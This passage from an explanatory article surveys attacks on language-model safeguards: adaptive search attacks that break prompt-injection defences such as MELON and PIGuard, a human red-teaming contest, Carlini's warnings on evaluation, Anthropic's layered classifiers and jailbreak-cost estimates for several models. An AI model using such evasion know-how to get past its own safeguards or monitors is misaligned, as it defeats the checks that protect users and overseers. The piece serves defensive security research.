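| Spotlighting, added to Meta-SecAlign | Prompt injection | 1% | 99% | Search |
| MELON, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt injection | 0% | 89% | Search |
| PIGuard, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt injection | 0% | 71% | Search |

Adaptive attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, though most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Low success rates for fixed attacks are almost no evidence that a defence works. GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, resisted AgentDojo's fixed attack every time, but the search attack succeeded against it in 75% of cases.

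MELON is an example of why attackers need to know the defence. It runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a neutral request to summarise in the second run. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from planted text rather than the user's request. Against one Llama model, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked. When the search was given a description of MELON, it soon found texts that had different effects in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

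Another difficulty for detectors is that many successful injections looked like part of the task and contained no obvious command to disregard the user. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text. PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other detectors, but it cut the share of user tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

Some defences made attacks harder. PIGuard raised the typical number of queries needed to attack Gemini from 13 to 46, which is still very few, and spotlighting lowered the success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The search stopped after 800 queries, and Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

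They left out CaMeL and similar designs because attacks on those designs are certain to fail in most of the chosen test cases, but they don't regard the designs as a general solution.

Training against weak or ready-made attacks gave little protection against stronger ones, as with the image networks trained on FGSM. Circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign all used training examples prepared beforehand.

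### People against search

In the contest, participants wrote texts to plant in an agent's data, watched the agent work and learned whether they had fooled it. Nobody told them which defences were in use. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens in the attack, so participants kept looking for shorter attacks. Every challenge had at least one successful attack.

People and the search attack both tried 29 of the same combinations of model, defence and task. People collectively succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets one run of the search per combination against the combined results of many people. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. One run of the search was therefore about as good as a skilled individual, and hundreds of runs might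 have matched the group.

People play a larger part in attacking language models than in attacking image classifiers. Nobody can work out by hand which of 150,000 pixel values to raise by two brightness levels, but PGD does it in seconds. A gradient gives a reliable direction for changing pixels but only a rough guide to swapping words. An attack on an agent also either works or fails, so the result doesn't show whether a search is getting closer, and Nasr and colleagues needed a second model to score the attempts. A person who reads a refusal can often guess what caused it and try a different approach. Much of what works on chatbots, such as a believable pretext or a conversation that slowly changes direction, depends on meaning, for which nobody has a good formula.

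Nasr and colleagues compare this with ordinary computer security, where experts use automated tools but find the best attacks themselves. They advise designers to try to break their own defences by hand and to make them easy for others to test.

### Carlini's warning

Nicholas Carlini, who had broken many of the image defences, was already worried about this problem in a talk to AI alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Carlini said that researchers had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years and made very limited progress, even though they could easily check their work. Anyone who can train an image classifier can also attack it with gradient descent.

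Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defence from a leading security conference. The defended network classified 92% of ordinary pictures correctly, but 100% of a sample attacked with the designers' own code. Since the attack had made the network more accurate, Carlini reasoned that following the gradient in the opposite direction might make it less accurate. He changed one character in the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. Progress on the best defences had also slowed. The robustness of the best CIFAR-10 networks, as measured by AutoAttack, rose steadily until 2020 and then levelled off.

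Carlini expected language model defences to be harder to evaluate than image defences. Carlini said of an image defence, "I can tell you in two days whether or not it works", but didn't think anyone could do this for a language model. Asked whether text might be easier to defend because there are far fewer possible inputs, Carlini agreed that it might be, but said nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had succeeded. Carlini advised the audience to choose safety problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first.

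*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, 2025) expanded on this worry. Attacks on image classifiers have a clear goal and a clear limit on how much the image can change. With chatbots, people disagree about whether a reply is harmful, and the attacker can type anything. It is also unclear what counts as an attack, since a model that repeats a harmful sentence on request gives the user no new information. A proof of robustness also needs a limit on the input, which chatbot attacks don't have.

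Judging the results is also difficult because researchers mostly use a language model as the judge. An attack may fool the judge too, and a defence can look better than it is if it contains a filter similar to the judge. A defence that blocks every reply the judge would classify as harmful gets a perfect score, however many harmful replies the judge misses. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

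Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers say whether they are studying a real security risk or trying to understand the science, and that those trying to understand the science pick small, precisely defined problems. They also list objections to their own view. One is that jailbreaks may in principle be a simpler problem than adversarial images, because an image classifier has to be able to give every label in the right circumstances, while a chatbot should never help with certain things. Another is that imperfect safeguards may be good enough if there are several of them.

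### Safeguards in layers

The best evidence for these objections comes from companies that put other programs around the model. *Constitutional Classifiers*, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2025, describes one such system. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of what is and isn't allowed in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons. A language model used this list to write many examples of allowed and forbidden content in different languages and styles, including disguised requests. The researchers then trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. An attacker therefore has to get past the model and both classifiers with the same input.

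Anthropic tested an early version of its defence by inviting outsiders to get answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total but did not find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten. However, this version refused far too many harmless requests. A later version's refusal rate on ordinary traffic was only 0.38 percentage points higher than an unguarded model's, and it needed 23.7% more computation. It cut the success rate of a large set of automatically written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but a participant in a public contest found a universal jailbreak within a week.

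*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor to Constitutional Classifiers that uses less computing power. A quick check screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which reads the reply together with the messages that led to it. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and Anthropic reported strong protection against universal jailbreaks after 1,700 hours of testing.

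Nasr and colleagues were sceptical about detectors, and found that combining several did not stop their attacks. Their results are compatible with Anthropic's because the two tested different systems under different conditions. Most of the detectors Nasr and colleagues broke were small classifiers based on BERT that had to recognise any kind of injection, and in many cases the attacker could see the detector's confidence score. Anthropic's classifiers are larger, cover a few narrow subjects and also read the output, and the people testing them had fewer advantages. The results therefore show that layered defences can make an attack take much longer, but not that they would stop an attacker with full knowledge and a large budget.

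In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and more than 7 hours on the later one. They had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, tested GPT-5 for OpenAI before the model's release in 2025. According to FAR.AI's report *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse were stronger than those of o3, an earlier model. The testers still got past all the real-time safeguards, and OpenAI dealt with the weakness before release.

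### Current models

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into parts, used a program to recombine them and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It then estimated how much an attacker using the program would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

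| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |

FAR.AI credits the two strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, and says defences already exist for every weakness it found in the others. The figures are for an attacker with little skill who uses this program. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and for some models an expert could find ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

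Whether $14,000 is a high enough price depends on what a safeguard is for. Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defence works at all, so they assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and don't count a defence as secure if a day on a cluster of graphics processors would break it. No price in the table is high enough by that standard. A company trying to stop casual misuse can reasonably see a rise from $58 to $14,000 as a success, especially if it also closes the accounts of people who keep trying. But someone planning a serious attack might well pay $14,000 or switch to a less protected model.

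FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. Under three attacks, it complied with 98% to 100% of requests in every field, and its answers remained nearly as competent as usual. One attack took about 15 minutes of effort because it reused a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model unchanged. DeepSeek has released the model's parameters, so it can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

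The Chinese Kimi models have similar weaknesses. The UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, according to NIST, the US standards agency. It was much less capable of this than the best American models. In November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that this later version complied with 0.3% of harmful requests made directly, but up to 99.4% of similar requests when it was attacked.
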